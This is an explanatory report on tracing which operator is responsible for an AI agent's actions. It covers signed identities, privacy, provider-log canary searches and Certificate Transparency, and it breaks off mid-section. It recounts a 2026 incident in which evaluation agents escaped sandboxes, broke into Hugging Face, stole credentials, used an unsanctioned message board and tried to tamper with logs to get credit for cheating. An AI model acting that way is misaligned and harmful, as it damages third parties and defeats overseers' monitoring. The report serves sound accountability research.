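# Attributing the actions of AI agents: lessons from Certificate Transparency and email authentication

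## What it means to attribute an agent's action

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts on other systems in pursuit of a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents book travel, write code, send messages and buy things, often on computers whose owners never agreed to deal with them. Attributing an agent's action means linking it to the agent, organisation or person responsible for it. Signed identities and public logs can provide that link, but only if enough agents use them and enough receivers check them. This kind of rollout has already happened twice on the internet, with web certificates and email authentication.

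Suppose Dana asks a shopping agent to order a water filter for less than $40. A start-up sells the agent and runs it on rented cloud servers. The agent passes the job of finding stock to another firm's sub-agent, which visits a shop's website. Because of a bug, the sub-agent opens 300 baskets instead of one and fills them all with filters, so nobody else can buy one there for an afternoon. The shop's engineers find 300 sessions in their logs from one IP address, which belongs to a large cloud company with thousands of customers. No order has gone through, so the shop has no name, card or delivery address. It can block the IP address, which may also block some paying customers, but it can't tell whose agent this was or whom to ask to stop it.

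### Who sees what

Dana is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The start-up is the operator, which deploys the agent and controls its instructions and tools. The firm behind the sub-agent is also an operator, though Dana has probably never heard of it. Both agents call models hosted by a model provider, which logs each call against an operator's account. An intermediary may stand between the sub-agent and the shop, such as a web gateway that filters the shop's traffic or a payment network at checkout. The shop is the verifier, the party that receives a request and could check any proof of identity that came with it.

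Dana knows what she asked for and what the agent reported back. The start-up has its own agent's instructions and the message to the sub-agent, but nothing after that unless the other firm shares its records. The gateway handles requests to many shops, so it might detect the same odd pattern elsewhere. The model provider has a detailed record of its part. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider sees the text that crosses its own interface and the account behind it, but not the agent's tools or what the agent did to anyone's website. The shop sees what happened to its website but not the account behind the agent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had the same problem in 2026 when an autonomous agent broke into its systems.

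Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers create the same difficulty and that ordinary investigation works. Legal process and server logs would probably lead the shop to the right firm eventually. Their objection is that this doesn't scale to many incidents, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations, and nobody would run one over 300 baskets.

### Identification, authentication, authorisation, attribution

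Identification is a claim about who is calling, such as a line of text in the sub-agent's request that names the software. Authentication checks that claim, and the shop needs it because any program can send the same line. Authorisation determines what the caller may do, for instance whether Dana's agent may spend $60 when she set a limit of $40. Attribution comes after an action, when somebody wants to know who is responsible for it.

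In practice, a service can know one of these without knowing the others. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that a service can know which software is making a request and still have little idea whether to allow it. An agent can also prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it.

Many agents today can't properly authenticate. A common credential is the API key, in effect a long password that a program sends with each request. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, points out that these keys don't prove identity, because anyone who gets hold of one can use it. Giving an agent a user's own password is worse, because the service may then be unable to tell the agent from the user. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent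 identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

The agency's plans don't yet cover the shop's problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask separate questions about identification, authentication, authorisation, and auditing with non-repudiation (making it impossible to deny an action later). But the project concentrates on agents inside enterprises. For now it leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and to the shop the sub-agent is one of these.

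He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, divide attribution into linking an action to an agent and linking that agent to a legal person or company. They argue that a harmed party has a legal remedy only if both links are reliable. Even a complete record of what an anonymous agent did doesn't identify anyone to sue. They add that the person identified may not be the one responsible, because somebody can register agents in a stand-in's name. Their argument is about fraud, damage and broken contracts, but many everyday problems are milder. The shop mostly wants the baskets emptied, and for that it needs a working contact at the firm that runs the sub-agent.

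### Four things "agent identity" can refer to

"Which agent was it?" has at least four different answers.

| Identity of | In the example | What the shop could learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | The sub-agent's product name and version | Is this a known product with a known fault? | Which copy did it, and for whom |
| The running instance | The one process that opened 300 baskets | Which actions belong together? What needs shutting down? | Who runs it |
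| The operator | The firm behind the sub-agent | Whom can the shop contact, block or sue? | Whose task it was |
| The user | Dana | Who asked for the purchase? | Whether the agent did as she asked |

Otsuka and colleagues draw slightly different distinctions, between the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. They keep these apart because a credential for one gets mistaken for assurance about another. A certificate for a running process shows that the other party to a connection is a trusted process, but does not guarantee what that process will do next. Flanagan reports that engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, discussed one such confusion at their 2026 San Francisco meeting, in which an existing login standard blurs the distinction between a piece of software and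 one running copy of it.

The shop mainly needs to know who the operator is, because the operator can fix the bug and look up the instance and the customer in its own records. The example involves two operators, so the shop may also need the delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants by which Dana authorised the start-up's agent and that agent authorised the sub-agent.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and domain names

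Authentication between strangers on the internet mostly relies on key pairs. A program generates two mathematically linked values, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives to anyone who wants it. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes a digital signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone else can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. If even one digit of the order changes, it returns false. In a sound scheme, no publicly known method recovers the private key from the public one in any practical time. The advantage over an API key is that the agent proves it holds a secret without sending it.

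A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. For SHA-256, a common hash function, the string is usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Signing software usually hashes a message and signs the hash. Hashes can also protect a log. If every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who kept the latest hash can detect a later change to any earlier entry, because all the following hashes would change. A transparency log is a public record built on this principle, in which the keeper can add entries and outsiders can detect deletion or alteration.

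A public key is only a number, so the verifier still has to know whose it is. Very often, a domain name such as example.com identifies the owner. Domain names are unique, their owners control what appears under them, and a shop can look one up without having met the owner. The start-up can therefore publish its public key at an address under its domain, sign each request with the private key, and name the domain in the request. If the private key leaks, the start-up replaces it and keeps the domain name and its reputation. Web certificates and email signatures tie keys to domains in much the same way. However, domains are cheap, and a valid signature from one registered yesterday shows very little beyond the fact that whoever controls the domain signed the request.

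### Where agent IDs came from

In January 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues) proposed three basic measures: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that both the companies running agents and the services agents use would keep for later investigation. An identifier's designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved.

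Five months later, in *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) expanded the identifier to include both a unique string for one instance, which they define roughly as one user's session, and attributes such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to parent and child agents. Those links would let an investigator trace the sub-agent back to Dana's shopping agent. They also listed three ways to cheat: altering an ID in transit, inventing one and attributing it to somebody else, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encryption in transit addresses tampering, and a signature addresses invented IDs. Misattached IDs are harder to address, and they suggest binding each ID to the particular output it accompanies.

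*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) expands the proposal, drawing a comparison with roads and licence plates, and explains why existing identifiers are inadequate. IP addresses change, and many people share them. An OAuth token, the credential behind "log in with" buttons, works at only one service and can't connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. The paper also notes that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even the first organisation that installs it.

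In May 2026, scientists, AI companies and government institutes meeting in Singapore made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents. They ask for unique, verifiable identifiers and for limited-scope credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. Counterparties should be able to check whom they are dealing with, investigators to attribute actions afterwards, and somebody to intervene when an agent malfunctions. Under the guidance, developers should build the means of issuing credentials, operators should renew them when an agent or its model changes, and cloud platforms should tie them to one computing environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

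### The privacy objection

An identifier that lets a shop trace Dana's agent can also let others track Dana. If her agent presents the same ID to the shop, a pharmacy, a letting agency and a recruiter, any two of them can compare records and discover that they have the same customer. If one knows her name, the other can then learn it too.

*Private Again* (2026) describes how the web's tracking industry already uses cookies, IP addresses and device fingerprints (combinations of browser settings, fonts and screen size) to build profiles, which data brokers keep for years and refine with each transaction. Agents could make this tracking harder, since an agent can shop with virtual cards, temporary email addresses and parcel lockers. A compulsory, unforgeable identifier for agents would undo that privacy gain.

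Flanagan argues that agent traffic can reveal more than browsing does. A list of airline websites shows that somebody wanted to fly, but instructions to an agent might also show that she needed a flight that suits a medical condition, below a certain price, in time for a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. Chan and colleagues had made the general point in *Visibility into AI Agents* that where agents stand in for people, information about the agents may amount to information about the people, and the companies that serve agents become a convenient place to watch those people from. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that advertisers or political actors could record an agent's ID and try to steer that agent, and that services might rank users by their records and turn some away unfairly. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal for agent identity, also warns that its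 identity claims may allow tracking across services.

One reply is that the start-up can sign as itself. Thousands of customers then share one signature, which doesn't identify Dana. This doesn't work for people who run a personal agent under a personal domain, because the operator is the user, so the signature identifies them.

Another is a pairwise identifier, a different pseudonym for each shop. The start-up can compute it as *p* = H(secret, Dana, shop), where H is a hash function and only the start-up knows the secret. If it hashed only Dana's email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. A shop can use *p* to recognise and block a returning agent, but two shops can't match their records by comparing *p*. The start-up can still link the records, so it can combine complaints from several shops about the same agent.

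Pseudonyms still leak information. He and colleagues note that a stable identifier links everything an agent does within a single service, and that signing every call instead of every session makes actions easier both to attribute and to link. The rest of the data can help identify people too. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measured this on exported traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, using a score on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that an attacker always ranks matching records above non-matching ones. Pseudonyms that lasted a whole run scored 1 in all three workflows tested. Shorter-lived ones scored 0.5 in one workflow, but 0.88 and 0.96 in the other two. An attack that used general similarity instead of matching identifiers still reached about 0.78. These were small tests on logs, not on web requests, but they are evidence against assuming that a pseudonym makes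 someone anonymous.

The remaining reply is to disclose identities on request. Chan and colleagues stress in the 2025 paper that binding an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing that identity, since a trusted party can hold it and release it when there is cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. China has built a national version. According to He and colleagues, some of whom work for the bodies behind it, the Ministry of Public Security holds the verified identity and the State Information Center holds the link between agent and pseudonym, so a legal authority must compel both to name anyone. They admit that this protection is institutional and that a state able to compel both agencies can bypass it. They wrote before the public launch and report no measurements from use. Each agent also receives a nationally unified address, which services could presumably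 use to combine their records of Dana's activity even without knowing her name.

None of this removes the objection, which is a good reason not to require IDs everywhere. *IDs for AI Systems* itself recommended limited trials in settings such as large payments and contact with people, with services staying open to agents without IDs.

### Coverage: who signs, who checks, who enforces

Even if both operators in the example signed every request, the shop would learn nothing unless somebody checked the signatures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that carry a valid identity or log entry and that someone checks. It helps to distinguish three measures: how much agent traffic is signed, how much of the signed traffic reaches a party that verifies it, and how often a missing or invalid identity has consequences, such as a refusal or a slower connection. These consequences are usually called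 enforcement, and without them an operator has little reason to sign.

Different organisations control each share. In the arrangement described in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the platform that runs an agent signs requests on behalf of end users, and Cloudflare, whose gateway stands in front of many websites, validates the signatures. The operator can't decide alone whether an agent that doesn't sign is turned away, because as agents move from one organisation's systems to the open internet, the controls over them move out of the deploying organisation's reach and towards shared infrastructure, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

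At the end of 2025 very few agent products signed their requests. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* records one among 30 prominent agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. This count doesn't give the share of traffic that was signed, since a single popular agent may account for a great many requests. Still, it shows that adoption was partial, with some legitimate parties using a scheme and others not. A shop that refused every unsigned agent during such a period would turn away Dana's along with the abusive ones, and a missing signature would do little to help it tell them apart.

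## Tracing agents that carry no identity: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and private data. The agents carried nothing that identified their operator. For about a week, Hugging Face had a detailed record of their actions but did not know who ran them. Then OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident.

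### Who knew what, and when

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. By then the company had used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The attacking software appeared to be built on a security research tool. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was driving the software, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own part in the attack.

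In August OpenAI gave its side in a technical report, which makes it possible to put the two companies' dates next to each other.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | Agents in internal evaluations reach the public internet, and OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 | Agents break into production systems | – |
| By 16 | Detects the intrusion and shuts it out | – |
| 16 | Discloses the attack, model unknown | – |
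| 17 | – | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | – | Gets an alert about its own systems, links it to an evaluation and starts shutting that down |
| 20 | Recognises the credentials, a hostname and a storage account | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 | – | Announces that the agents were its own |

The date of first contact is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk that OpenAI gave in early August, puts it on 16 July, not 17 July.

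OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, but nobody had connected them with Hugging Face. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been keeping in a storage account that belonged to a user of another company's service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the hostname of an OpenAI server. A shared credential alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since several thieves can find the same leaked password, but the hostname and the account made a coincidence very unlikely.

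This was partly luck. OpenAI was looking only because of the alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without that alert, OpenAI might have had no reason to contact Hugging Face again. The companies had been in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI asked only whether it was a victim. Hugging Face's public disclosure didn't include a hostname or account name that another company could have looked up in its own records. If the two companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have found the match three days sooner.

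The attribution is solid. OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on 21 July, and Hugging Face's records agree with its account. OpenAI later commissioned an outside analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For that week, Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated test environment), that used an unsanctioned message board. A list of the running instances involved would therefore be very long, but Hugging Face needed to identify the operator, which was OpenAI.

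### Would an agent ID have helped?

Agent identity schemes would probably not have helped much here. OpenAI never meant these agents to reach the internet, so it had no reason to issue them keys for signing web requests or to enter an unreleased research model in a public registry of agents. Any scheme that relies on operators to enrol their agents will miss those that reach the internet unintentionally.

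OpenAI could instead have attached an identity to everything leaving its research network, even if it expected no traffic. But some of the agents' traffic reached Hugging Face through other companies' services, so a label added as it left OpenAI's network might have been lost along the way. The agents also used Hugging Face users' credentials. A verifier that checked those credentials would have found them valid and attributed the agents' actions to those users.

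Hugging Face could have refused all automated requests without a valid signature. That might have kept out the agents, along with many legitimate scripts, but it wouldn't have identified the agents. The machine-bound credentials that the Singapore guidance recommends look more useful here, since these agents relied on credentials they had found. Machine-bound credentials make a break-in harder, but they also don't tell the victim who attempted it.

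OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that its test environment's controls were supposed to address. Yet until early July, many research workloads shared one credential for an internal software service, so OpenAI couldn't use it to tell one agent from another. Separate credentials would have made it easier to work out which test was misbehaving.

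Knowing the source isn't enough if nobody acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to the same kind of evaluation. They identified it correctly, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

Hugging Face had none of this information. It would have benefited from a way to ask every company that hosts models whether these events appeared in that company's logs.

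### How a canary search works

Chocron and colleagues designed a protocol for asking that question using the model provider's account-linked logs. If the victim can get a canary, meaning something distinctive, into the text that an agent sends to its model, the provider can later search the logs for it. The agent needs no ID, and its operator doesn't have to register or cooperate.

The protocol has four steps. An authority, meaning a body that acts for the victim and that providers have agreed to deal with, carries out the first two. In the case of the shop with 300 baskets full of water filters, it would go like this:

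1. The authority works out what the agent reads, picks one or more canaries at random, keeps the choice secret and places them in that content. The shop might add an invented stock code to its product page, with a new code for each visiting session.
2. The authority notes the time *τ* at which the agent read the page. It then sends every participating provider the canaries, a time window from *τ* − *δ* to *τ* + *δ*, and the number of canaries that should count as a match. The margin *δ* allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
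3. Each provider searches the model inputs of all sessions that were active in the window. The search runs inside the provider's own systems, so the authority doesn't see anybody else's sessions.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that match and looks up their accounts. It can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend the account, or it can give the result to the authority for an investigation.

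In step 1, the authority can contact the agent directly if it answers messages or phone calls. If the agent only visits resources, the authority has to predict where it will go next and leave canaries there, with a trigger that records when something reads them. If the authority guesses wrong, it loses a chance to find the agent, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else.

A *lexical canary* is an exact string, such as a filename, a case number or a random identifier, that a plain text search can find. A standard random identifier has 122 random bits, so two sessions will practically never contain the same one by chance. Two sessions can still share one if their agents read the same page, so the shop needs a new code for each session.

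An exact string may not reach the model intact, though. A voice agent's software may transcribe a reference code incorrectly, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. A *semantic canary* is a property of the content that survives such changes, such as its meaning, style or structure. For example, a caller could sound angry and keep returning to one topic, or a page could have the layout of a library catalogue. The provider detects these properties with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise them.

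Plenty of callers are angry, so one semantic canary identifies nobody. The authority therefore starts from a list *N* of possible properties, draws a secret set *K* of *k* properties from it, and works all of them into the content. If *P*(*x*) is the set of properties that the provider detects in session *x*, the session matches when

|*P*(*x*) ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*,

that is, when it has at least *m* of the *k* chosen properties. A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but misses more of the sessions that the authority is looking for.

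The credentials stolen from Hugging Face were already close to a lexical canary. Chocron and colleagues allow any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input to serve as one, as long as it is unique within the window. The credentials were long, random and known to Hugging Face, and they ended up in the models' inputs because the agents passed them to one another. Once Hugging Face had replaced them, it could have sent the old ones, which no longer worked, to every large provider with the times of the theft and asked each provider to search for them. This would have worked even after the agents had gone, when it was too late to plant a new canary. OpenAI and Hugging Face made much the same comparison by accident on 20 July, but it covered only one provider.

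### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they used a small open-weight model to generate 200,000 twelve-turn chats covering 41 everyday scenarios, with 30 writing habits as possible canaries. For web agents, they put canaries into 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared these with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For hacking agents, they built an agent on another small open-weight model and set it fifteen practice challenges on isolated servers. The detectors in this setting could recognise 28 properties.

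Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly against operators who weren't trying to hide. The search recovered every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's response, if the string reached the model. Getting the string to the model was harder. Ordinary page-cleaning software kept nearly all the visible web canaries for which the paper plots results. When a language model extracted the page's content first, some were lost, but each plotted canary still got through more than 60% of the time. The shop should therefore put its code where the agent needs to read, such as beside the price, rather than in the page's hidden data.

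Semantic canaries involve more of a compromise. The table gives results for operators who don't resist.

| Setting | Canaries placed (*k*) | Needed for a match (*m*) | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
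| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking challenges | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The table's last column matters more than its high detection rates, because providers have to search many unrelated sessions to find the one they need. Suppose 100,000 conversations are active in the window. At the first setting, about 1,500 of them match by mistake. At the stricter setting, about 200 do, and there is a 21% chance that the right one isn't among the matches. That evidence is too weak to justify suspending an account. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, which seems right.

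A second round with new canaries would shorten the list considerably. If errors in the two rounds were independent, fewer than one of the 200 innocent sessions would match again on average, and the right session would match both times in about 62% of cases. Real errors are probably not independent, because if a customer's conversations resemble the first canaries, they are likely to resemble the new ones too.

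The same problem affects canaries within a single session. In the hacking challenges, the detectors found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in an unmarked session, or about 22.5% of them. If each property occurred independently at that rate, *p* = 0.225, the chance of finding at least five of a given seven would be

C(7,5)*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

The measured rate was 3.8%, nearly five times as high. Properties evidently tend to occur together, which is expected because a page that looks like a university's also looks like a library's. A provider would have to measure the rate of false matches on its own traffic, because it can't calculate that rate from how common each property is.

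There are other reasons for caution. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues didn't compare them at equal lengths, so the extra text may have helped the detectors. They measured the rate of false matches in the hacking challenges on only 150 sessions, so a single error changes it by 0.7 percentage points. They acknowledge that they chose the detectors' sensitivity for those challenges after seeing the results. The synthetic chats came from one small model and are presumably more alike than a real provider's traffic, although it is hard to know whether that would raise or lower the numbers.

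Operators who actively resist are a harder case, and lexical canaries aren't reliable against them. Semantic canaries worked well on web pages, less well in the hacking challenges and poorly in conversations, where a well-informed operator could defeat most searches at the first setting in the table. Placing more canaries restored some of the lost detection. Chocron and colleagues argue that resisting impairs the agent's work, because the canaries are part of the information the agent needs for its task. It did so in their tests, sometimes severely. But they mostly measured this damage at different settings from the detection rates, so the results don't establish how much an operator would have to impair the agent's work to avoid a particular search.

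The computing time for a search depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the total size of the provider's logs. In a benchmark of lexical searches over 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the tokenised text that models use, which providers already store, was about twice as fast as searching characters. A large provider would have many more sessions to search, but it could easily divide a text search among many machines. Semantic searches need more preparation, because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window and keep the necessary data until a request arrives.

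### Access, trust and participation

The authority must be able to influence what the agent reads, and do so in time. That is easy for a shop whose pages an agent keeps visiting, or for the target of a scam who can answer the next message. It is harder in a fast attack. According to The Decoder, the Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, and a victim who notices on the third day can only search for things the agent has already read.

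Providers also have to trust whoever asks. Chocron and colleagues want to restrict requests to authorised parties, log each request for audit, and have someone review a match before acting on it. These safeguards matter because the method could be misused, for example by a government that places a canary on a banned newspaper's website and asks which accounts sent agents to read it. The method still protects ordinary users' privacy better than a permanent ID, because a provider would look for Dana's session only when somebody had a complaint.

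An authority usually won't know which provider to ask, so it has to ask all of them. If the right one doesn't take part, the search finds nothing, and the authority can't tell whether any provider was involved. This is a coverage problem too, but a smaller one than getting thousands of operators to sign their agents' requests, because far fewer companies host models. Providers would also have to search their own internal tests. A search of OpenAI's customer accounts in July would have missed the agents, because OpenAI itself was the operator.

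The provider's logs also need to be out of the agent's reach. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs to get credit for cheating. OpenAI found no case where this changed the records its graders and monitors relied on. Logs on an operator's own machines might be less safe, which is a reason to use the provider's.

### When there is no log to search

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to store prompts or answers after responding. A search the next day would find none of their prompts or answers. The provider would probably still have billing records of which accounts were active at the time, but on a busy service that could be most of them.

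As a partial workaround, the authority could send its canaries before the agent reads them, so that the provider could check requests as they come in and record only that a particular account had matched. That could work for an agent that keeps coming back, such as a persistent harasser, but not for an attack that was already over. Customers who had paid for zero retention might also reasonably object. The short-lived store that Chocron and colleagues propose for semantic searches could also breach a zero-retention contract, depending on the contract's wording.

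Self-hosted models are a more serious limit. If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, there is no provider, account or outside log. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol. The protocol does cover open-weight models that run on a hosting company's servers, as long as that company keeps logs and takes part.

They argue that the exclusion matters less than it might seem, because the strongest models are mostly available only through providers, and even capable attackers accept depending on a provider to use them. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some serious attackers use hosted models, but not how many avoid them. Anthropic itself reported the first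 case, and a provider can report only attacks that pass through its own service.

Hugging Face's response to the intrusion is evidence on the other side. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. No provider has a log of that analysis, because the attacker's data stayed on Hugging Face's servers. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 could have done what OpenAI's agents did, since analysing an attack is different from carrying one out. But on 16 July, with the complete record of the attack available, Hugging Face still thought an open-weight model might have been used.

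If it had been one, a canary search would have found nothing at any provider. Investigators would have had only ordinary methods, such as tracing servers, payments and stolen accounts. They could have asked the company that rented out the hardware, but although such a company knows who its customer is, it normally keeps no record of what a model on its computers reads.

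## Certificate Transparency: how browsers made public logging near universal

A canary search depends on private logs, which the company holding them must agree to search, whereas anyone can read the public logs of web certificates without permission. By the end of 2025, Chrome, Safari and Firefox all required proof that an ordinary website's certificate had been logged before they would open the site. Most website owners did nothing to bring this about, and many have probably never heard of Certificate Transparency.

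### Any authority could vouch for any site

When a browser opens a shop's website over an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate, a signed file that ties the shop's domain name to its public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers come with a list of trusted CAs, and any CA on the list can sign for any website. Choosing a careful CA therefore doesn't protect the shop, because an attacker can get a certificate for the shop's domain from a careless one.

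In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a widely trusted Dutch CA, and obtained a certificate for Google's domains. Somebody then used it against internet users in Iran, placing a fake Google server between them and the real one. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs after the certificate was discovered. The certificate carried DigiNotar's signature, which identified the issuer. But Google didn't know that the certificate existed, because CAs didn't have to tell domain owners which certificates they had signed.

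Three Google engineers proposed a remedy in *Certificate Transparency*, also known as RFC 6962 (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). CAs would submit every new certificate to public logs, and browsers would eventually refuse any certificate that wasn't in one. Logging gives a domain's owner a chance to see a bad certificate and have it revoked, but it doesn't stop a CA from signing one.

### From precertificate to browser check

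A certificate is easiest to use if it carries its own proof of logging. But adding the proof changes the certificate, so the log can't have signed the finished version. CAs get around this by logging a draft:

1. The shop asks a CA for a certificate and proves that it controls the domain.
2. The CA prepares a *precertificate*, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a "poison" marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs this draft and sends it to several logs. The signature is binding, so wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate.
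3. Each log checks that the draft's signatures lead back to a CA it recognises, which keeps out spam and ensures that there is a known issuer to blame. It immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT), a signed promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
4. The CA removes the poison marker, inserts the SCTs, signs the finished certificate and gives it to the shop.
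5. When Dana's browser connects, it checks the CA's signature. It then strips out the SCTs to reconstruct what the logs signed, and verifies each SCT with that log's public key. The browser already has the keys of the logs its maker accepts, so it doesn't need to contact a log.
6. Each log adds the entry to its public record. Programs called monitors download new entries and can alert the shop to a certificate it never ordered.

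The shop only acts in step 1, which it had to do anyway. A server can also send SCTs separately while setting up the connection, but then its operator has to configure it to.

If an attacker who controls a CA logs a bad certificate, the victim can find it, and if the certificate isn't logged, browsers reject it. To avoid both outcomes, the attacker must get SCTs from logs that then fail to publish the entry, so outsiders need a way to check the logs too.

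### How a Merkle tree exposes a dishonest log

A log stores its entries in a *Merkle tree*, a structure that reduces the whole log to one short hash. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
            /            \
          m                n
       /     \          /     \
      i       j        k       l
     / \     / \      / \     / \
    a   b   c   d    e   f   g   h
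```

The letters *a* to *h* are hashes of the eight entries. Every other value is the hash of the two values below it, so *i* = H(*a*, *b*), *m* = H(*i*, *j*) and root = H(*m*, *n*). Changing any certificate therefore changes the root. Before hashing, the log puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

Suppose the shop wants proof that its certificate is the fourth entry. The log sends an *inclusion proof* of three hashes, *c*, *i* and *n*. The shop hashes its own certificate entry to get *d*, then computes:

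*j* = H(*c*, *d*), *m* = H(*i*, *j*), root = H(*m*, *n*).

If the result equals the root the log signed, the certificate is in the tree. To fake the proof, the log would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, or log₂ *n* rounded up for *n* entries. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte.

An inclusion proof covers one version of the log. A log could include the certificate today and drop it tomorrow, so monitors also ask for a *consistency proof* between two versions. Say a monitor saved the root when there were six entries, which was H(*m*, *k*). There are now eight, and the log sends *k*, *l* and *m*. The monitor checks that

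H(*m*, *k*) = old root and H(*m*, H(*k*, *l*)) = new root.

The same *m* and *k* appear in both, so the first six entries haven't changed. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes. A simple chain of hashes would also reveal tampering, but the monitor would have to process every new entry to check it. Some agent registries use similar logs.

Neither proof stops a log from keeping two trees and showing one to the shop and the other to everybody else. The log signs each root, so two conflicting roots are evidence that its operator can't deny, but somebody has to compare them. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and monitors to exchange roots routinely. Eight years later, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling wrote in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) that mechanisms for this were still in development and that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party.

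Browsers don't do most of this checking. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) explains that Firefox verifies the SCTs as extra signatures but doesn't check the tree. Keeler, a Mozilla developer, broadly accepts an earlier criticism that the design is complicated for the "relatively weak security properties" it delivers in practice. An attacker still needs a CA and at least two logs to cooperate, which is much harder than breaking into one CA. But if they do cooperate, Dana's browser won't detect it. Hardenize, a company that tests websites' security settings, describes the remedy as auditing the SCTs that browsers receive in real use, and Chrome had begun doing this by 2022.

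### Penalties, from a missing name to a blocked site

Publishing the design didn't produce coverage. Browsers did, by raising the cost of an unlogged certificate in stages.

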